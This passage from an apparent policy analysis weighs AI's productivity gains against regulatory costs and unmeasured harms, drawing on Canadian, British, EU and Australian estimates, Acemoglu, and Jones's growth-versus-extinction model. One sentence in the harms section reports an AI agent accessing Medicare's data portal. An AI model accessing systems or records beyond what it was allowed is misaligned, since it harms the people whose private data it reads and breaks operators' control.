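Canada has a consistent series on business use of AI. According to Statistics Canada data that Agyekum cites, 6.1% of businesses used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the second quarter of 2024, 12.2% a year later and 19.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The table compares these figures with the adoption paths behind the British estimates. The 2026 values for the government's scenarios are calculated from the government's own equations.

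| Share of firms using AI | 2024 | 2026 | 2030 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, slow | 5% | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| UK government, medium | 5% | 8% | 19% | 47% |
| UK government, fast | 5% | 8% | 22% | 60% |
| BCG | | 8% | 29% | 64% |
| Canada, measured | 6% | 19% | | |

Canadian firms started from almost the same level as the British scenarios and rose as far in two years as the medium scenario does in six. If Canada keeps adding seven percentage points a year, it will reach 47% in 2030, four years before the British medium scenario does. Britain may not follow Canada's path, and the British figure of 8% fits the government's path very well, but only under the narrow definition.

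The share of firms that use AI can be higher or lower than the share of workers employed by those firms. In a hypothetical town with nine shops of five people each and one bank with 155 staff, only the bank uses AI. That is 10% of firms, but they employ 78% of workers. Colajanni's study for the European chambers of commerce, *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that small firms lag behind large ones in adopting AI in every country it covers, so the share of firms generally understates the share of workers.

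Firms may also not know how much their staff use AI. In the spring of 2023, two months after Noy and Zhang's experiment, 27% of the participants who had not been given ChatGPT said they had used it for their job in the past week. That is more than four times the share of Canadian firms that reported using AI a year later, though people who take part in online experiments are not typical workers.

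A bank counts as a user even if only its marketing department has a chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reports that adoption is growing fast but that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. The difference between light and heavy use is large. Among the developers He and colleagues followed, who all had the same tools available, light users gained nothing.

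The formula needs the share of exposed *work* for which people use AI, which hardly any surveys measure. Korinek and colleagues estimated that share at 10% for mid-2026. If Australia was at the same point, adoption would have to grow by about 24% a year to reach the Commission's 70% by 2035. Canadian firms' adoption grew by 57% in the latest year, so that pace is possible for a while. But growth usually slows once those who can adopt most easily have done so, so 70% still looks optimistic.

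### What national statistics show so far

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on total US productivity appears small so far. Productivity has grown faster in recent years, but they attribute most of the speedup to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The effects on jobs also look small and mixed, with some signs of change for early-career workers. Most of this analysis dates from June 2026.

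The economists Humlum and Vestergaard used Denmark's unusually good administrative records on individual workers and found that chatbots had only small effects on earnings and hours, as Agyekum notes. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the Danish effects at under 1%. This is evidence against a rapid upheaval in the labour market. It is weaker evidence about productivity, because an employer can keep the whole benefit of faster work without changing anyone's pay or hours.

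Colajanni's results look more favourable. European data for 2021–2025 show a positive and statistically significant relationship between AI adoption and labour productivity, strongest for image recognition and process automation. But this may be because more productive firms adopt AI first. He and colleagues saw this pattern among individuals: early adopters at their company were nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues before they used AI. Colajanni's method partly addresses this problem by removing fixed differences, but it can't rule out that firms adopt AI when they are already improving.

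AI is easiest to see in the investment figures, but these measure spending rather than productivity. Colajanni puts the expected 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at $725 billion or more. Such spending adds to GDP in the year it happens, minus the value of any imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on imported chips, GDP is $3 billion higher that year, even if the computers are never used. This contribution ends when construction stops, whereas a productivity gain means that the same people produce more every year.

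Investment in data centres can't confirm a headline figure like Australia's 4.3%, because that figure is supposed to come from using AI, not from building the infrastructure for it. Carollo and colleagues found that the building boom had pushed up the prices of memory chips and other equipment enough to raise overall US inflation.

### Too much optimism or too little time

The productivity gain expected from AI by now is small, so its absence from the statistics doesn't necessarily mean the models have failed. Korinek and colleagues estimated that AI was involved in 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. If AI cuts labour costs in that work by about a quarter and labour makes up 60% of total costs, multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of 0.2% since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The UK government's medium scenario implies a gain of about 0.6% between 2024 and 2026. Australia's total factor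 productivity recently fell by 0.53% in a single year, and statisticians could easily miss either gain among swings of that size.

Small measured effects are therefore compatible with both large and small gains by 2035. The main reason to think the models are too optimistic is that productivity gains shrink between the task and the finished product. They are smaller in workplaces than in trials, and smaller in software releases than in lines of code. Software is also a favourable case, because the work is digital, the users are skilled and a computer can partly check the results. If 180% more coding produces 30% more software, a hospital or a building firm could easily keep an even smaller share of the gains it makes on individual tasks.

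The opposing case is that gains lag behind adoption. Firms have to train people, reorganise work and connect AI to their data before it raises productivity. Statistics count the hours spent on this but not the know-how that results, so measured productivity can dip first and rise later, which economists call the productivity J-curve. If five people in a hypothetical firm of 100 spend a year setting up AI, the firm produces 5% less that year with the same staff. Even if it produces 10% more in every later year, a study that ends after twelve months will find only the drop. One group making this case points out that the computers firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also changed how they worked. The group's own company took ten months to reach its target, even with unlimited tools and an explicit order from its leaders.

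AI also keeps changing during the wait. Autocomplete raised developers' commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside developers brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. An input taken from GPT-3.5 in early 2023 describes a technology few people would choose today. Carollo and colleagues also see AI speeding up research, including research on AI itself, an effect the standard formula leaves out.

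Delay explains the evidence better so far, because even fairly optimistic models predict effects mostly too small for statisticians to have measured by 2026. Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66% productivity gain over ten years now looks too low, because savings on office tasks are larger than those Acemoglu used and adoption is rising fast. But this doesn't make the largest estimates right, because they also require firms to use AI for most suitable work and to remove the bottlenecks in review, approval and demand that have offset much of the gain in software development.

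### Data that would settle it

Comparing firms over several years would help to tell the two explanations apart. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Comparison | If the models are too optimistic | If gains are only delayed |
|---|---|---|
| The same firms one and four years after adoption | The gain has levelled off | The gain has grown |
| Late and early adopters, the same time after adoption | Late adopters gain less | Late adopters gain about as much |
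| The same tasks with older and newer models | Finished output barely improves | Finished output keeps improving |

Evidence so far is mixed on whether developers' gains from AI tools keep growing. In a study by He and colleagues, the average gain was 32% after three months, 27% after six and 41% after nine, which looks more like a plateau than a steady climb. Yet individual developers gained more the more they used the tools.

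Agyekum's proposed study of Canadian firms would supply much of the missing evidence. It would link tax records and payrolls with surveys of AI use, and score each firm's exposure by the jobs its staff held before ChatGPT came out, so that the firm's later success can't influence its score. The design separates two reasons gains might flatten: fewer additional firms adopting AI, and each new adopter gaining less. It would also check for gains that come at a competitor's expense. If one estate agent uses AI to win clients from another, its productivity rises while the industry's barely changes, and only the industry's gain belongs in a national figure.

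Randomised trials would give clearer evidence of cause and effect, but people who will work without AI are becoming hard to find. Microsoft ended its part of Cui and colleagues' experiment early because developers in the comparison group wanted Copilot too. At the company He and colleagues studied, only 36 developers worked without AI after the last model release in the study. Researchers can still assign people to older and newer models at random, as Merali did. That measures how fast AI is getting better at work tasks, but not how much it adds compared with no AI.

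Adoption would be the easiest input to improve. Statistical offices already ask firms whether they use AI. If they also asked workers how many hours they spend on each kind of task, and how many of those hours involve using AI, forecasters could replace the adoption figures of 23%, 50% and 70% in their models with a measurement.

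## Studies of what AI rules cost and how they affect adoption

A safety rule can cost the economy in two ways. Compliance cost is what firms spend to meet the rule, for example on tests, records and outside auditors. Opportunity cost is the benefit people lose because the rule delays or prevents a use of AI. Suppose a bank has an AI system that saves it £100,000 a year on loan applications, and a new rule makes it spend £40,000 a year on documentation. The bank keeps the system, and the rule costs £40,000 a year. If the documentation cost £120,000 a year, the bank would drop the system and lose the £100,000 saving. A survey of compliance spending would miss that loss, because the bank would spend nothing on compliance.

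Most published estimates cover compliance cost, because researchers can calculate it by multiplying a cost per system by a number of systems. They can't estimate opportunity cost without knowing what firms would have done without the rule.

### What the EU's AI Act was expected to cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it published estimates of the cost per system. It expected the supplier of a high-risk system worth about €170,000 to spend an extra €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. It expected the organisation using the system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

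The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, worked on the supporting study for the European Commission. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) quotes that study's total as €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025. The total depends heavily on the share of firms that have high-risk systems, which the study put at 10%. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) points out that the study gave no reasoning for this figure.

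In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from large technology companies, published a much larger estimate, putting the cost of the AI Act at €31 billion over five years. That averages about €6 billion a year, two to four times the total in the supporting study, on which the Center had drawn. CEPS replied that the Center had applied costs meant for high-risk systems to AI spending in general, and had assumed that no firm already met any of the requirements. CEPS was defending its own work, but it was right about the scope. The Act puts most of its duties on high-risk systems, so a calculation that ignores the distinction can overstate the cost several times over.

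All of these figures are forecasts that researchers made before any firm had to comply.

### Britain's estimates for three kinds of regime

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology compared three ways of regulating AI. The lightest would give existing regulators a set of advisory principles. The second, which the department preferred, would give those regulators a legal duty to consider the principles. The third would create a new AI regulator with binding requirements modelled on the EU's draft Act. The sums below are ten-year totals in 2019 prices, discounted at 3.5% a year.

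| | Advisory principles | Duty on regulators | EU-style law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms selling AI that take action | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Other firms using AI that take action | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Compliance cost per high-risk system | £3,698 | £3,698 | £36,981 |
| Reading and understanding the rules | £3 million | £5 million | £34 million |
| Compliance | £107 million | £202 million | £6,664 million |
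| Profit lost from banned systems | £48 million | £48 million | £484 million |
| Cost to government | £45 million | £132 million | £385 million |
| Extra profit from greater trust | £36 million | £36 million | £57 million |
| Net cost | £168 million | £351 million | £7,510 million |

For the EU-style law, the department calculated compliance costs for 2023 roughly as follows:

1. About 8% of firms have high-risk systems, at £36,981 each, and 39% have other systems that deal directly with people, at £3,305 each. Averaged over all AI systems, that is about £4,300.
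2. Some 573,000 British firms use AI, and the 40% that develop it in-house have to comply. The department assumed that they pay half the normal cost, which comes to £513 million.
3. Another 3,388 firms sell AI, and they pay £49 million.

Firms whose main business isn't AI would therefore pay 91% of the total cost, or about £2,200 each per year. Campaigners could use this calculation to say either that the law would cost businesses hundreds of millions of pounds or that it would cost a typical firm little more than the price of a laptop.

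The cost per system is the least certain part of the estimate. The European Commission's three amounts add up to roughly £12,000 to £19,000 per system. The British figure is two to three times as high, even though the department based its modelling largely on the EU's assumptions. The difference in cost between the EU-style law and the lighter regimes is also mostly an assumption. The department had no data on what firms would spend in response to non-binding principles, so it assumed 10% of the EU cost.

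Some of its other choices make the EU-style law look cheaper than it might be. The calculation includes no costs for firms that buy a finished system, although Australia's guardrails would have covered those that used one in a high-risk setting. The estimate of the time firms spend reading the rules is also a minimum. For the lighter regimes, the department assumed that a small firm would take three hours to read 60 pages, at a cost of £109, and left out legal advice and training.

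Direct costs to business under the EU-style law average £834 million a year. The same department later estimated that AI would add £117 billion in 2030 in its medium scenario and £55 billion in its slow one, so the costs equal about 0.7% or 1.5% of the expected gain. The true shares are somewhat higher because the costs are in 2019 prices. The preferred option would cost businesses £30 million a year, or less than 0.03% of £117 billion. Even if the unit cost were badly wrong, compliance costs would be far below £117 billion, so a strong economic case against such a law has to be based on the AI use that would be lost.

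### How Frontier Economics modelled the response to a rule

The UK government also paid the consultancy Frontier Economics to estimate how AI firms, investors and customers would react to regulation. The main analysis dates from May 2022, according to the Frontier Economics annexes, and came out in March 2023. It compares an EU-style central regulator with a system in which existing regulators supervise AI in their own sectors and all AI firms meet light minimum duties.

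In the model, a firm facing compliance costs first passes half of them on to its customers. Each £1 added to prices reduces AI sales by 50p. If the remaining half is more than the firm's profit, the firm closes or never opens. Otherwise it may cut its spending on research, which lowers its later sales.

The burden of compliance depends heavily on a firm's size. Frontier's assumptions imply that the average small AI firm had sales of about £1.8 million and a profit of £177,000 in 2020. With two high-risk products, it would spend £68,000 a year on compliance under the EU-style regime, or 38% of its profit. A large firm with ten such products would spend £283,000, or 4% of its profit. When customers absorb half the cost, a small firm with high-risk products stays open if its sales exceed about £340,000 a year.

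Frontier Economics found that bans would reduce AI sales more than compliance costs would, because bans remove firms of every size while compliance costs close only the least profitable. Under the EU-style regime, Frontier assumed that 3.2% of AI firms would face a ban, equivalent to about £370 million in 2023 sales. It assumed half that share for the sector-based system because it expected specialist regulators to identify dangerous products more precisely.

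The sector-based system came out cheaper overall, but the consultants acknowledge that this was largely because of that assumption. Its total compliance costs were higher. The light duties apply to every AI firm, so the average small firm would pay about £7,900 a year, compared with £7,600 under the EU-style regime.

The consultants had little evidence for many of these inputs. They interviewed seven AI businesses, held a workshop with seven more, and spoke to one regulator and two AI experts. They found no estimate of how sensitive AI customers are to prices, so the 50p is an assumption. They also concluded that nobody could yet quantify how much harm either system would prevent, so the model compares lost sales with gains from trust but includes no figure for the reduction in risk.

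The results also can't be subtracted directly from a headline figure. Frontier counted the sales of British AI firms and removed imports, so the model leaves out a British accountant's use of an American chatbot. A lost sale may cost the customer more than the price of the product. If a £1,000 program saves a builder £5,000 of work, banning it removes £1,000 from AI sales but leaves the builder £4,000 worse off.

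Neither British study estimates the cost of duties on developers of the most capable models. The government's EU-style option follows the April 2021 draft of the AI Act, which did not contain separate duties for general-purpose models. Multiplying a unit cost by hundreds of thousands of firms would make no sense for a law that covers only a handful of developers.

### How much trust could add

If people trust AI more because of a rule, they may use it more. Both British studies include this effect, using the same chain of estimates. For the EU-style law in 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology calculated:

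- Trust rises by 0.08 points on a five-point scale.
- Only 40% of the risks that customers worry about are ones that AI rules address.
- For each point by which perceived risk falls, purchases rise by 12%.
- Multiplying these gives 0.38% more purchases, or about £43 million in a market of £11.2 billion.
- At a profit margin of 10%, AI firms earn about £4 million more.

The 12% comes from a study of online shopping, and the changes in trust are Frontier's own judgements, made after its interviews. The calculation of the 0.08 is also flawed. Frontier listed six provisions of the EU-style law and multiplied each one's effect on trust by the share of the market it would reach. These effects add up to 0.485 points, but Frontier divided the total by six to get an average, even though three of the provisions have no effect on trust. Under this method, adding another provision with no effect would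 lower the law's estimated gain in trust.

With the sum instead of the average, purchases would rise by 2.3%. That may be too high, because experts at the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation told Frontier that regulation might increase trust relatively little. Frontier also says rules could make people trust AI less by drawing their attention to the risks.

The British studies also count only part of the benefit, because they include the extra profit of firms that sell AI but leave out the productivity gains of firms that use it, which the headline figures measure. If AI's contribution to the economy rose in step with purchases, a 0.38% increase would add about £450 million a year to the £117 billion, and a 2.3% increase would add £2.7 billion. Complying with the EU-style law would cost businesses £834 million a year. Whether the law would reduce or increase AI's total value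 could therefore depend on the effect of trust, which nobody has measured well.

The experts and businesses that Frontier consulted agreed more about which duties would build trust. They expected most of the effect to come from telling people when they are dealing with AI and how it works, provided that this doesn't become a formality. They expected assessments of high-risk systems to do little for trust, because most people would never hear of them. That is plausible for consumers, but a hospital choosing diagnostic software is more likely to ask whether anyone has tested it.

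### What privacy law can and can't show

The Productivity Commission used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018, as evidence that rules discourage innovation. It cited findings that venture investment fell by 24%, the number of new apps halved and firms stored 26% less data. These effects are large, and they are based on what firms and investors did rather than what they said in surveys.

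The three results imply different amounts of economic harm. One purpose of the law was to reduce the storage of personal data, so part of the 26% reduction was intended. An app that is never released is a clearer loss, but the size of that loss depends on how many people would have used the app.

The investment result may exaggerate Europe's loss, because studies of this kind often compare Europe with the United States, and investors may simply move money from one to the other. One such study, by Jia and colleagues and cited by Frontier Economics, found that venture funding for European firms fell by a double-digit percentage relative to American firms, with the largest effect on the youngest companies. If Europe and the United States each receive 100 in investment, and a European law causes investors to move 10 to the United States, Europe then has 90 and the United States 110. European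 investment is now 18% lower than American investment, although Europe has lost only 10%.

How well these results apply to an AI rule depends on its design. The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that handles personal data. A law that treated all general-purpose AI models as high-risk could have a similarly wide effect. A law limited to high-risk uses would directly affect far fewer firms, perhaps the 8% that the British government assumed. Lost investment in start-ups matters less to a country that mostly buys its AI from abroad, because its firms can still adopt foreign products. Most of Australia's A$116 billion comes from using AI, so a fall in local venture investment would not reduce that figure by the same proportion.

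Frontier expected AI regulation to have a much smaller effect on investment than the 24%. It used an index of how often newspapers write about uncertain economic policy, which rose by 0.19 points in the month the GDPR took effect and by 2.57 in the month of the Brexit referendum. A study of Spanish companies found that a one-point rise in the index reduces smaller firms' investment rate by 4.7 percentage points. Frontier assumed that an EU-style AI law would also add 0.19 points, which would lower the rate by 0.9 percentage points from a starting level between 13% and 16%. Investment would therefore fall by about 6% to 7%, an effect Frontier expected to last two years.

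This method probably misses some of a law's effect, because a newspaper index for the whole economy barely moves when a law worries one industry. But Frontier's distinction between a temporary shock and a permanent cost is useful. If investors hold back because they don't know what a law will require, much of the effect should fade once they find out.

### Whether firms fear rules or unclear rules

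Surveys give some support to the idea that uncertainty about regulation is a bigger obstacle than regulation itself. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reports that companies interviewed for a government study of the AI industry saw only the uncertainty as a barrier to growth. In another survey, 70% of businesses wanted more information to help them follow the law on collecting, using and sharing data.

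In a 2020 European Commission survey, 27% of British firms said that the reputational risks of AI held them back, and 17% named "the need for new laws or regulation". The EU averages were 17% for reputational risks and 27% for new laws. The department took the British answers to mean that firms had little appetite for a radical change in the law. But a firm that names a *need* for new laws as an obstacle may be asking for more regulation. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about firms that have taken up AI since.

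Unclear rules can stop a use of AI. When Meta shut down Facebook's facial recognition system in 2021, for example, it cited growing social concerns and a lack of clear rules from regulators. A clear law might have let Meta keep the system under certain conditions, or it might have banned it. Many privacy campaigners would count the closure as a benefit.

The British government roughly estimated how much more businesses might spend on AI if regulation were clearer. It had two forecasts of that spending for 2025, £119 billion and a more optimistic £139 billion, and assumed that better regulation would close 10% to 20% of the gap. Firms would then spend an extra £2 billion to £4 billion a year. This is spending rather than benefit, since firms would have to give up something else to pay for it. The government left the estimate out of its totals.

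Uncertainty is an argument against vague proposals, including Australia's guardrails, whose threshold for models is unsettled. But pausing a vague proposal also leaves firms uncertain about what the government will eventually require. The Productivity Commission recommended that the government complete and publish its reviews of existing law as soon as possible, which would shorten the wait.

### What two percentage points of adoption would cost

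The Australian model shows how a rule's effect on adoption translates into money. Suppose a safety rule lowered the Productivity Commission's adoption rate from 70% of suitable tasks to 68%:

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those for which using AI pays off | 70% | 68% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 14% | 13.6% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 16.4% | 16.4% |
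| TFP gain | 2.30% | 2.24% |
| Labour productivity gain | 4.34% | 4.22% |
| Extra GDP per year | A$116.0 billion | A$112.7 billion |

The rule would cost A$3.3 billion a year by the end of the decade, or 2.9% of A$116 billion. The two percentage points are invented, and no study gives the true number.

A two-point fall in adoption would be a large effect for a rule that covered only high-risk uses. If such uses made up 8% of everything firms did with AI, as in the British assumption about firms, they would account for 5.7 of the 70 points, and firms would have to abandon more than a third of them to lower the rate by two points. A rule that also covered general-purpose models could more easily cause such a fall by making ready-made products slightly more expensive or less useful. If adoption of those products fell from the Commission's 90% to 86%, the overall rate would fall from 70% to 68%.

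Another rough estimate starts from compliance costs. The British estimate of £834 million a year for an EU-style law is about 0.7% of the £119 billion that businesses were expected to spend on AI in 2025. In McKinsey's scenario of more expensive deployment, each 1% added to the cost of AI removes about 1.1% of its value. If the same ratio held in Australia, a 0.7% increase would remove about A$0.9 billion a year, the same as lowering the 70% to about 69.5%. This assumes the compliance cost is spread over all uses of AI, but it would fall mainly on high-risk ones.

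Firms that kept using AI would also have to pay for compliance. Scaled to the size of Australia's economy, the British estimate of that cost is about A$1 billion a year. Adding the loss from the hypothetical two-point fall in adoption brings the total to a little over A$4 billion a year. If the rule instead increased trust enough to raise adoption from 70% to 71%, Australia would gain A$1.7 billion, which is more than compliance would cost.

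Delay can be expensive even if adoption eventually reaches 70%. If the A$116 billion builds up evenly over ten years, a rule that delayed every use of AI by a year would cost A$11.6 billion in each year of the decade. A rule that delayed only high-risk uses, which make up 8% of the total, would cost about A$0.9 billion a year. If a duty to test new models before release delayed all the gains by one month, it would cost just under A$1 billion a year. That estimate is probably too high, because firms could keep using the previous model while they waited.

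## Estimates of the harms that the figures leave out

Whether a rule is worth a cost such as A$3.3 billion a year depends on how much harm it prevents. None of the headline figures measures harm, and some harms increase them.

### How GDP can rise when people are worse off

GDP measures what a country produces in a year, whatever the reason for producing it, and not what the country owns. Suppose an attacker uses AI to break into a hospital's network and ruins servers worth A$5 million. The loss itself doesn't reduce GDP. If the hospital buys replacements made in Australia, the A$5 million counts as investment. GDP rises if the people who make them would otherwise have had no work. More often they would have made something else, so GDP stays about the same and the hospital goes without a scanner it had planned to buy. GDP falls if the hospital cancels operations during the attack, but it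 doesn't include the pain patients suffer while they wait.

How spending on protection affects the figures depends on who pays. A household's subscription to a scam-blocking service counts as consumption, and a government's fraud investigators count at what they cost. But when a bank pays a security firm A$1 million, the value added by the firm and its suppliers rises by A$1 million and the bank's falls by the same amount, so the total doesn't change unless the bank raises its fees. Stolen money doesn't count, because theft moves wealth without producing anything.

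Privacy has no market price, so GDP does not directly measure its loss. In 2026 an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. If an agent reads someone's medical records, that person loses privacy, but GDP changes only if somebody pays for lawyers or repairs.

A hypothetical example shows how such externalities affect the case for a rule. A delivery company uses AI to plan its routes, which adds 100 to the value it produces each year. The new routes run past schools, and residents would together pay 130 to avoid the noise and danger. GDP rises by 100, but people are worse off by 30 overall. A rule that keeps the vans away from schools costs the company 20 and removes 120 of the harm. With the rule, the total effect is a gain of 70 instead of a loss of 30, but anyone who looks only at GDP would count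 the rule as a loss of 20.

### Acemoglu's calculation of harmful new tasks

Acemoglu tried to put a number on this problem in the paper that contains his 0.66% productivity estimate. He considers new tasks that earn money but leave people worse off, such as manipulating customers or attacking computer systems. He first estimates how large these activities could be:

- Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, TikTok and X had revenues of about $460 billion, or 1.64% of US GDP.
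- Spending on IT security was at least $78 billion, or 0.28%.
- Attackers are assumed to spend a third as much as defenders, or 0.09%.

Together these come to 2% of GDP. For the harm per dollar, Acemoglu uses an early version of an experiment with American students. On average, users wanted $53 a month to give up TikTok or Instagram on their own, but would have paid $19 a month to get everyone in their network off the platform. If the companies capture the whole $53 as revenue, each dollar of revenue comes with 36 cents of harm:

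welfare effect = −0.36 × 2% of GDP = −0.72% of GDP

Revenue from these activities could raise GDP by 2%, even though the activities would leave people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72%. (One passage in the published paper misprints this as 0.072%.) The loss is slightly larger than the productivity gain Acemoglu estimates, but he doesn't subtract one from the other, and he calls the numbers "merely suggestive".

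The 2% is the weaker input. It measures the size of existing industries, and nobody knows how much AI will add to them. Alphabet accounts for two thirds of the $460 billion. Its $307 billion is worldwide revenue, including search and cloud computing, so dividing it by American GDP overstates the share. Advertising is also mostly a cost to other businesses, so GDP would rise by less than the platforms' revenue. And there is no reason to expect a dollar spent on IT security to come with the same harm as a dollar earned by TikTok.

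Acemoglu assumes that platforms earn $53 a month from each user. They probably earn less, which would make the harm per dollar larger than he estimates. If they earned half as much, it would double.

### How far the social media experiment carries over

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results, and a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), explains the method. The researchers asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks. They then drew an offer at random, and students could receive it only if their earlier answers implied they would accept, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The researchers also asked how much students would need if other participating students got an offer to leave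 too, and if every participant at the university left.

| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, with non-users included | $43 | $9 |

With these final values, the harm per dollar falls from 36 to 29 cents, and Acemoglu's estimate of the loss falls from 0.72% to 0.59% of GDP. Including non-users raises the estimate to about 1.0%. Applying the 29 cents only to the revenue of Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, where the experiment's results apply most directly, gives a loss of 0.16% of GDP.

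Bursztyn and colleagues call a product a trap if people feel they have to use it because others do, but would prefer that it didn't exist. 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. The researchers found no trap for a maps app, which only 5% of respondents wished didn't exist. The problem is therefore specific to products that hurt people who don't use them.

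Most office uses of AI look more like the maps app. A person who uses a chatbot to summarise a report doesn't affect people who read it themselves. Marginal Revolution makes this point about the image generator Midjourney, in a question about whether people use it only because their friends do or because they find it fun. Job applications could be an exception. If some applicants use AI to send 200 polished letters each, the others may have to do the same, and employers then have far more to read without finding better staff.

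*Contra Acemoglu on AI* also objects that Acemoglu gives no evidence that harmful new tasks will outweigh useful ones. That is a fair criticism of the 0.72% as a forecast for AI in general. The experiment is much better evidence about the algorithms that already choose what people see on social media. But that evidence is only for students, and Bursztyn and colleagues expect the size of the effect to differ in other groups.

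### Prices for fraud and failed automation

Published cost estimates for particular harms usually include harm that AI did not cause. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) wrote that AI was fuelling an increase in online scams, which cost Australians A$2 billion in 2024, but that figure covers scams of every kind. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre had put the loss at A$2.7 billion for 2023, so the total fell by about a quarter while AI was spreading. Nobody can tell from the total whether AI slowed that fall.

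The amount that AI adds to fraud losses is the difference between actual losses and what criminals would have stolen without AI. Counting every case in which criminals used AI overstates this amount. If scammers succeed 1,000 times with cloned voices, and 700 of those scams would also have worked with a human caller, AI has added 300 successful scams.

Banks also use AI against fraud. The Productivity Commission cites the Commonwealth Bank, where customer-reported fraud fell 30% thanks to measures such as AI-powered transaction alerts. AI could therefore reduce scam losses on net.

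In 2024, the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could help push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, or growth of 34% a year. But internet crime losses reported to the FBI had already grown by about 37% a year between 2019 and 2023, mostly before criminals had good generative AI. The predicted growth is no faster than the earlier trend, so the forecast isn't evidence that AI will add to losses.

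UTS points to Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that wrongly demanded repayments from welfare recipients and has cost taxpayers over A$2.4 billion to put right. Robodebt relied on crude averaging of people's yearly incomes rather than AI, but it shows how much one bad decision rule can cost when a government applies it to hundreds of thousands of people. The A$2.4 billion doesn't include the distress of those who received the demands, and the refunds within it are transfers, which don't count in GDP.

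These amounts are small compared with the cost of a rule that takes A$3.3 billion a year from the economy. If AI caused a quarter of Australia's scam losses and a rule prevented half of that, the rule would save A$250 million a year. Preventing one failure as costly as Robodebt every decade would save another A$240 million a year, bringing the total to about 15% of A$3.3 billion. To justify its cost, a rule that expensive would have to prevent harms that have no price, or rare ones that are much larger, but a cheap rule could recover its cost by preventing ordinary fraud and errors alone.

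The calculation can include harms that have no market price. When Australian officials assess a regulation, they value each death prevented at A$5 million to A$6 million. At that value, a rule costing A$3.3 billion a year would break even if it prevented about 600 deaths a year.

### Whether AI's risks are new

The Productivity Commission's approach centres on comparing AI with a world without it. Since the Commission considers few of AI's risks wholly new, it wants regulators to deal with the *additional* risk that AI creates. In an earlier paper, *Regulating AI*, it asks governments to weigh the expected harm from AI against the expected cost of reducing it, and to compare AI with real alternatives instead of aiming for zero risk. This is a sensible standard. A hiring system that discriminates, for example, should be compared with managers who also discriminate, and it might be less biased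 than they are.

AI can make a familiar risk much larger. The Commission accepts that AI lets people do antisocial things more cheaply and at a greater scale, and that this has made deepfakes and the manipulation of public opinion much more significant problems. If a scam call costs A$5 in wages and brings in A$2,000 when it works, the scammer needs one success in 400 calls to break even. If AI lowers the cost to 5 cents, one in 40,000 is enough. The law against fraud would be the same, but the police would have a hundred times as many calls to trace for each successful scam.

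Critics think the Commission was stricter about evidence of harm than about evidence of gains. The Human Technology Institute in Sydney wrote in its submission that the interim report forcefully presented AI's economic potential, even where it was speculative, but treated harms Australians were already experiencing more sceptically. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* objects that the projected A$116 billion leaves out the unmeasured costs of misuse, regulatory failure and social disruption.

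The criticism of the numbers is justified, because the Commission published a dollar estimate of AI's gains but none of its harms. Such gaps are common because, as Frontier Economics points out, most analyses of a regulation's impact focus on compliance costs. But readers can easily take a missing estimate to mean zero, particularly in a chart that shows gains of A$116 billion.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

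Past losses are little help with a disaster that has never happened. Economists have instead asked how large a risk people should accept in return for growth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, models this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version, society can use AI for as many years as it likes. Each year consumption grows by a rate *g*, and there is a chance *δ* that AI kills everyone. People should stop when

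u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g ÷ δ

Here *c* is consumption, *u(c)* is the wellbeing it brings in a year, and *u′(c)* is the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The right side is the growth people get for each unit of risk. As people become richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left side rises until it equals the right.

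Suppose a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and the yearly risk is 1%. The right side (growth divided by risk) is then 10. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, people should use AI for 40 years. They end up 55 times richer if they survive, but have a one-in-three chance of dying in that time. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a risk-aversion parameter of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. The answer therefore depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which is a fact about human preferences and not about AI.

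The headline figures justify little risk under this test, because the growth they predict is much smaller than Jones's 10%. The Australian estimate of 4.3% over ten years amounts to about 0.42% a year. If the whole world gained at that rate, and a year of life were worth six years of consumption, using AI would be worthwhile only at a yearly extinction risk below 0.07%.

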